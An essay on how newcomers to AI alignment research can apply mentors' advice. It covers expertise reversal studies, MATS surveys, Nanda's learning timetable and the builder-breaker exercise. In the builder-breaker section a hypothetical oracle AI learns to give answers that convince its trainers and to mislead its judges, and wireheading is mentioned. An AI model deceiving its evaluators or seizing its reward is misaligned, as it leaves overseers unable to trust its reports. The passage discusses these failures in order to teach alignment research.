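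Advisers often discover what they left out only when they see how someone used the advice. In *Every thought about giving and taking advice I've ever had*, a writer describes telling a friend to write about the situations in which they started procrastinating. Two weeks later the friend had done it a couple of times, found it useless and given up. The writer realised how bad the advice had been only after asking to see the notes. A mentor who asked only whether the friend was writing would have heard "yes" and might have blamed the failure on something else.

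### Help for beginners and help for experts

How much detail is useful in advice depends on what the reader already knows. Educational psychologists call this the "expertise reversal effect", where instruction that helps beginners is less useful, or even harmful, to people who know more. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes research on the effect since the mid-1990s. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a little new information in mind at once. A worked solution leaves a beginner with less to keep track of, but it gives an expert, who already knows the steps, unneeded information to process.

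The best recent estimate comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned 0.505 standard deviations more with a lot of support than with little, while students with more prior knowledge learned 0.428 standard deviations more with little support. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with a lot of support would outscore about 69% of beginners with little, and the average advanced student with little support would outscore about 67% of advanced students with a lot.

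The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Not all studies agree. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* mentions one in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more, perhaps because they are better at picking out the relevant information. There is also no clear boundary between low and high prior knowledge, so a teacher can't tell from the averages how much help a particular student needs.

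A mentor who supplies a problem and a list of first experiments gives a lot of support, while one who says "think for yourself" gives very little. If the effect carries over to research advice, a new graduate should do better with the first mentor and an experienced researcher with the second. The same person may need both approaches. A psychology professor who moves into alignment could be a beginner at training models and an expert at designing studies, and would lose time if a mentor treated them as a beginner at both or an expert at both.

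The studies measured how well students learned material that their teachers already understood. Alignment mentors also want newcomers to find things the mentors don't know, and support that speeds up learning might make such discoveries less likely. That was the worry behind Refine. The meta-analysis can't settle it, because the students weren't trying to learn originality.

### Do the best performers give the best advice?

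Newcomers usually look for advice from the most successful researchers. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested whether this works in simpler tasks, in studies with 8,693 participants in total. In one experiment, 100 people played six rounds of Word Scramble, a game in which players have a minute to find words in a grid of letters, and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played the game, some after receiving advice from a randomly chosen adviser.

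In one study, advice improved players' scores, but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. The best players thought their advice was the best, and so did the people who received it, although they knew nothing about who had written it. A study with darts gave similar results, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More*.

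To find out why the best players' advice seemed better, two assistants rated the advice on seven qualities, including how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. Top players made more suggestions, and the number of suggestions was the only quality that consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice. That number was unrelated to how much they improved. A forum post with twenty research tips may similarly impress newcomers more than one with three, whether or not they can use the extra tips.

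These results carry over to alignment research only in part. The advisers had played a word game for six minutes, so even the best were hardly experts, and they had never watched anyone try to follow their advice. A mentor with fifty former students has seen many beginners fail and may have adjusted their advice in response. But a Word Scramble player learns within a minute whether a tip worked, while a researcher may need a year. If people can't reliably pick out the best advice when they get quick scores, they will probably find it harder without them.

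Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out two further limits. Players had little time to absorb a long list of suggestions and might have benefited more over months. The studies also tested advice on how to do something, but people sometimes want advice on what to do. A billionaire investor may be unable to teach investing and still know which shares to buy. In alignment, a newcomer should want to hear from an expert that "three people tried that and it failed for this reason," even if the expert is no better than a second-year student at explaining how to run a first experiment.

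### When deadlines and employers reward something else

Newcomers can understand a mentor's advice and still have good reasons to ignore it. For example, Ines might be in a twelve-week programme, with the same assumptions about projects as before. She would need four weeks to read and two to write up her results, leaving six for experiments, just enough for one promising project. Her first project has a one-in-three chance of being promising. If it isn't, Nanda would advise her to drop it, but after two weeks on it she would have only four left, too few to finish another.

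If she follows the advice and abandons her weak project, she has a two-in-three chance of ending the programme with nothing finished, whereas carrying on would at least give her something to submit. Doing the reading before the programme starts would give her ten weeks for experiments and raise her chance of finishing a promising project from 33% to 70%. An extension would help even more. Without either, a mentor who tells her to abandon weak ideas quickly is asking her to put her next job application at risk.

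Nanda's guide tells beginners to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects without worrying about quality or public output. It also tells them that public research is their best credential, and that evidence of it should be a priority when they look for a mentor. Someone with enough time can follow this advice in order. Someone whose savings will last three months may have to skip the practice projects and start a first serious project before learning how to choose one.

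Mentors tell newcomers to form their own views, but the employers in the MATS Research interviews mostly wanted people to work within existing agendas. A newcomer who spends six months developing an unusual view of the alignment problem may follow the advice well but become harder to hire.

Nanda argues that exaggerating a weak result is a bad strategy even for someone acting selfishly, because experienced researchers are the most worth impressing and the least likely to be fooled. This should reassure someone applying to work with Nanda, but other applicants don't know who will read their work or how closely. Nanda also describes hiring managers as making uncertain bets with little information.

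It isn't clear how often such pressures change what newcomers do. AFFINE's participants doubted assurances that nobody would judge their output, so at least some people trust their experience of being judged more than such assurances. A programme could learn more by guaranteeing half of its fellows an extension at the start and comparing how many in each group abandon a weak first project.

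## What helps newcomers apply advice correctly?

Newcomers often can't tell whether they need a piece of advice or its opposite, so remedies work best when newcomers don't have to judge this alone. Some remedies involve setting a date for moving from one kind of work to the next. Others help newcomers hear objections to their ideas within an hour instead of a year, or discover that they have misunderstood a mentor before they act on the misunderstanding.

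### Learning in stages

Nanda's September 2025 guide gives beginners in interpretability a timetable:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics. This means about 200 working hours, so part-time learners can take longer. The basics include linear algebra, coding a simple transformer (the kind of network behind language models) from scratch, a few standard techniques and one software library for running experiments.
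2. Spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, such as repeating a published result on a newer model. After each project, take at least an hour to review what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.
3. Move on to sprints of one to two weeks. Review each one, then change to another project by default, unless the current one seems truly promising. Start practising how to choose problems, and write up the sprints that went well.

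Nanda orders research skills by how quickly people find out whether they used them well. A beginner learns within minutes that some code doesn't run, but may need weeks to see whether dropping a project was wise and months to see whether an idea was good. Nanda wants beginners to start with the skills that give quick feedback and rely on others for the slow ones, for example by taking a problem from a mentor or extending a published paper. In four weeks, a beginner who finishes a project every two working days can review ten sets of decisions, compared with none for someone who starts with a three-month project.

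Short projects also reduce the time lost to overconfidence. Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of an idea well before they can recognise a bad one. He thinks it can be good for them to pursue such an idea once or twice and find out they were wrong, which at this stage takes only a few days.

The timetable would help Ines, the slow reader in the earlier example, because she would have to stop reading on a fixed date, whether or not she felt ready. It might not help Viktor, who starts a new project every Monday even though, in that example, it takes two weeks to tell whether a project is promising. Two-week sprints would give him enough time to find out. With one-week sprints, which Nanda also allows, he could keep switching projects every Monday and still say he was following the guide. A sprint has to be long enough to give some sign of whether the project is working.

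The timetable is based mostly on Nanda's experience of supervising beginners, and he calls the guide deliberately opinionated. Results from ARENA, a course whose material he recommends, offer a partial check on the first month. The course teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety in London over five weeks, with the last week for projects. In summer 2026, its 26 participants rated their interpretability skills at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 afterwards. On average, they estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks.

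If that estimate is right, a newcomer working alone can't cover the whole course in a month. Nanda marks a few chapters as essential and tells people to be ruthless about the rest. The participants' self-ratings don't show that they could now do research, and ARENA had chosen them from 571 applicants. One participant thought the course had helped more by providing the structure and motivation to learn the material at all than by teaching it faster. A beginner studying alone may therefore need a deadline and a study partner more than a better textbook.

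### Building a plan and breaking it

The timetable relies on experiments that give quick answers, but someone who wants to know how to control an AI far more capable than today's can't run the decisive experiment. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) proposes a substitute in which people write a complete plan for avoiding disaster, look for a flaw that would ruin it, and then repair the plan or start again. Researchers call this builder-breaker, after two characters who argue in an earlier report on eliciting latent knowledge. One person can play both parts, although other people will usually find flaws that the plan's inventor misses.

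The post's example begins with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle, the first flaw and the first patch in the three rounds below come from the post. The rest applies an objection from Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*.

1. The builder proposes an oracle that makes good predictions and never acts in the world, so it has no reason to act against people. The breaker asks what happens if a competitor builds an AI that does act, six months later. The oracle may be safe, but it does nothing to prevent that disaster.
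2. The builder gives the oracle a job. It will warn people which research programmes would end in catastrophe and help them persuade other companies to stop. The breaker asks how anyone would train it to do this. Nobody knows the true answers, so trainers have to reward the answers that convince them. An oracle that predicts what its trainers will believe would score as well as one that predicts catastrophes.
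3. The builder asks people to judge imaginary situations as well, including one in which the oracle has misled its trainers, and to score that one badly. Training now includes evidence that misleading the trainers is bad, even if they would have approved at the time. The breaker replies that the oracle could mislead the people who judge the imaginary situations.

Each patch addresses the previous objection but moves the problem, from a rival company to the trainers and then to a second group of judges. The oracle was appealing because it had no reason to act against anyone, but after these patches it may have a reason to deceive the people who score it. The builder could try a fourth patch, but it would probably be more useful to write down that any patch must let people tell a true answer from one that is only convincing.

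Benson-Tilsen recommends that beginners work on full proposals, because people who examine only one component don't learn about "shell games", in which a plan looks sound because its hard part has moved to a component that nobody is checking. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* suggests that beginners break five proposals, do other things for a while, and then break one or two new proposals of their own and some from the literature. After a proposal fails, they should guess a general rule, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then argue against it.

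Beginners often can't think of a plan. They can start by describing how they expect AI development to go wrong, then look for a fix. If they have a plan but can't find its flaw, one commenter suggested asking how a human in the AI's position would get around it. If a human couldn't, beginners can imagine one who thinks ten times as fast and can make ten copies of themselves.

The exercise also gives people who feel stuck on the hardest problem something specific to work on. Demski suggests finding the words a plan depends on but leaves undefined, such as "agent" or "values", and trying to define them precisely enough to judge the plan. This is still difficult, but a newcomer who needs a definition for a particular step can at least check whether a candidate definition makes that step work.

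People can misapply builder-breaker too, most easily by treating the breaker's objections as predictions. Demski's example is wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. The objection is only that rewards can't rule this out, because an AI that wants to do its task and one that wants the reward could behave identically in training. Demski understands why readers of the alignment literature might think researchers are confident that wireheading will happen, but considers a plan that relies on it about as bad as one that relies on it not happening.

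A commenter on Demski's post objected that the exercise makes people abandon good ideas too early. For example, the builder might propose rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds. The breaker says the AI might learn to care about the reward instead of diamonds, so the builder gives up on simple rewards and designs something much more complicated. The commenter would rather find out by experiment which training conditions lead to which result. The commenter argued that people who keep treating possible dangers as certain end up searching a small and contorted part of the possible solutions.

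Demski answered that the builder can make this argument in reply to the breaker, and that players should go back to abandoned plans when they get stuck elsewhere. Demski was inclined to blame any bias on how people play rather than on the method. But beginners are the most likely to play badly, so they would benefit from writing down, next to each flaw, what evidence would show that it doesn't occur.

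### The alignment game tree

Wentworth used a group version of the exercise with the people he trained at MATS in summer 2022. In the game tree he describes in *MATS Models*, a group lists strategies for aligning AI, how each fails, how to patch the failures, how the patches fail, and so on. When a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, the group argues over the evidence for that assumption.

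The tree soon becomes unmanageable. If every strategy has three flaws and every flaw has two patches, one strategy leads to six patched versions after one round, 36 after two and 216 after three. The group then looks for obstacles that turn up on many branches and merges them. For instance, it may notice that human feedback, AI critics and oracles all fail when people can't recognise a wrong answer. Members who have watched three of their own plans fail this way are more likely to remember the problem than those who only read about it in a list.

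Wentworth's participants worked in teams of three, with one member acting as facilitator. When a teammate tries to explain a vague idea, the facilitator asks for concrete examples and summarises what they have understood, without steering or adding their own ideas. Wentworth found that practically everyone is too polite in this role and needs to ask for examples far more often.

People reported getting a lot out of doing each of Wentworth's workshops once, but he doesn't know how often they would have to repeat them, or whether the workshops teach lasting skills. Benson-Tilsen, who considers builder-breaker among the most important advice in the post, likewise describes having mentored people "with unknown success".

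### Predicting what a mentor will say

Wentworth also spent two days training participants to predict his own objections, and a third day on Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He thought this relatively costly and doesn't recommend that most groups copy it. Nanda suggests cheaper versions:

- Before a meeting, a newcomer writes down their questions and the answers they expect from the mentor, then compares these with what the mentor actually says.
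- They list at least 20 project ideas and rate each out of ten before seeing the mentor's ratings. They then discuss the ideas on which the two differ most.
- If they have no mentor, they read the introduction to a paper, stop, and predict its methods and main results before they continue.

The first two exercises give quick feedback on judgement that a project might take months to test, but the newcomer learns only what the mentor thinks. Jan Kulveit's worry that such training makes people think alike applies here too, although Wentworth's participants could sometimes predict when he would disagree without disagreeing themselves.

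A newcomer can keep their own views separate from a mentor's by recording three ratings for each idea: their own, the one they expect the mentor to give, and the one the mentor gives. If those ratings are 8, 4 and 3, the newcomer understands the mentor's taste fairly well but disagrees, so the two have something worth discussing. If the newcomer's own rating matches their prediction for nearly every idea, they may have come to agree with the mentor, or they may have stopped forming opinions. Trying to give reasons for a few of their ratings would help them find out which.

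Wentworth thinks most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work, and that his 2022 training programme saved the median participant, out of about a dozen, roughly three of those years. He bases the five-year figure on "very limited data" and calls his estimate of the programme's effect very tentative and subjective.

He based the three-year figure on his judgment that participants' project ideas were about as good as those of a typical person three years further on. But they had just spent days learning what he objects to, so he would probably have liked their ideas better even if the ideas were no more likely to work. He had no similar untrained group to compare them with, and a summer is too short to show whether they reached useful work sooner. The training could still be worthwhile even if he was far too optimistic, since saving twelve people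 six months each would add up to six years of research.

Wentworth suggests that programmes wanting to track progress watch how often participants switch projects or ideas, since people tend to switch after learning something that changes their view of the problem. He concedes that the measure would stop working if participants tried to score well on it.

### Checking earlier work and checking what a mentor meant

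Newcomers should spend a day searching for related papers before a long project. Nanda recommends using a language model with web search and asking it to support its answers with quotations, which the newcomer can check. A second model can look for mistakes in the first one's answer. Most of the papers found need only a skim, but a closely related one deserves a full and careful reading.

Someone who worked on the paper closest to a newcomer's project may know of unpublished attempts. Nanda advises writing to the first author, who usually did most of the work, because a famous last author probably has no time to reply. He suggests asking a specific question or requesting a short chat, since mentorship is a large commitment to ask of a stranger.

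Newcomers can also misunderstand advice they have heard directly. Nanda tells them to regularly restate what a mentor has said in their own words and ask for corrections, much as Wentworth's facilitators do with their teammates. Suppose a mentor tells Ines and Viktor to go fast. Ines asks whether this means starting a project on Monday with half her reading unfinished, and the mentor says yes. Viktor asks whether it means dropping his week-old project for a new one, and the mentor says no.

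Paraphrasing works only if the newcomer restates the advice as something they would do. If Viktor had said "so speed is important", the mentor would have agreed, and Viktor would still have dropped the project. Neither Nanda nor Wentworth offers evidence for paraphrasing beyond their own experience, but it takes a minute and deals directly with the conditions that a short rule leaves out.

### Regular meetings with a mentor

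When Nanda started supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can suggest a first problem, point out earlier work and notice flaws that a newcomer is too close to the work to see. Nanda thinks that pressing people to leave failing projects is one of the most valuable things he does as a supervisor. A newcomer who can't decide what to do next can also let the mentor decide, which may be the quickest way to stop searching endlessly for the best option.

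Some of the seven MATS mentors interviewed said that their weekly one-hour meetings would have been more productive if participants had explained themselves more concisely and put the most important points first. Mentors also noticed that many participants lost time trying to work things out alone, while the most promising ones asked other participants and nearby researchers for help.

In 2024, MATS surveyed former participants from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same of the other participants. Mentors who had little time or experience generally provided less value. The high rating for peers is encouraging for people without a mentor, because they can still find others to help them look for flaws in their plans.

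The 72 respondents were only 46% of participants, so about 157 people took part. The true share who valued mentorship that highly could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the others did, to 87%, if all of them did. A few replies were negative. One person felt afterwards that they had no place in the AI safety community, and another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

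Mentorship also seems to solve only some of the problems newcomers report. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what stood in the way of an alignment career, lack of mentorship was among the obstacles that shrank most by the end. But more than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle, which gives them a reason to stay with a weak project that might at least produce a paper.

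A larger survey, which MATS sent out in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. They credited the programme with helping them in several ways:

| What former participants credited | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

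Skills were the most common single answer, but the CV, connections and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered most and that people named skills less often, which is true only when those three answers are combined. The difference between having skills and having connections or credentials matters here because a good reference can get someone a job without making them any better at deciding when to drop a project.

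The programme's overall results have a similar problem. According to MATS, about 80% of its former participants now work directly in AI safety or security. But the programme is very selective. It made offers to about 120 of the about 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026, and many of the people it accepts would probably have found such work anyway.

MATS mentors see participants' research itself, but their ratings can't show whether somebody became more sceptical of their results or better at choosing experiments. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four successive cohorts. Mentors rated each person on four separate qualities, but the scores rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors formed one overall impression and applied it to all four.

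MATS also found that application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. Good mentoring could account for some of the rest, but so could luck or differences in how mentors used the scale. The surveys therefore support the claim that newcomers value regular contact with a mentor, but are much weaker evidence that this contact teaches them to apply advice well.

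### The three rules with their conditions

Newcomers without a mentor can check for some common mistakes themselves. The table restates each rule with the condition people tend to drop when passing it on.

| Rule | When it holds | Sign of misapplication | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go fast" | You are exploring, and you will check a result before you rely on it. | You drop projects before they can show anything, or write up a finding after one quick test. | Set a review date late enough for the project to show whether it is promising. Before writing up, run a control and look at random examples. |
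| "Work on the hardest problem" | You have a first step that could soon show you are wrong, and you can afford slow progress and less support. | You have spent months choosing a problem, or have drifted to an easier one without noticing. | Break several full plans, then pick one question they raise. List what your simpler version leaves out, or openly choose different work. |
| "Think for yourself" | You know the main objections to your idea, and someone can correct you. | You won't start until you have settled every big question, or you are repeating work you never looked for. | Write the idea down, spend a day looking for earlier attempts, and restate other people's views to them. Say whom you are trusting on the rest. |
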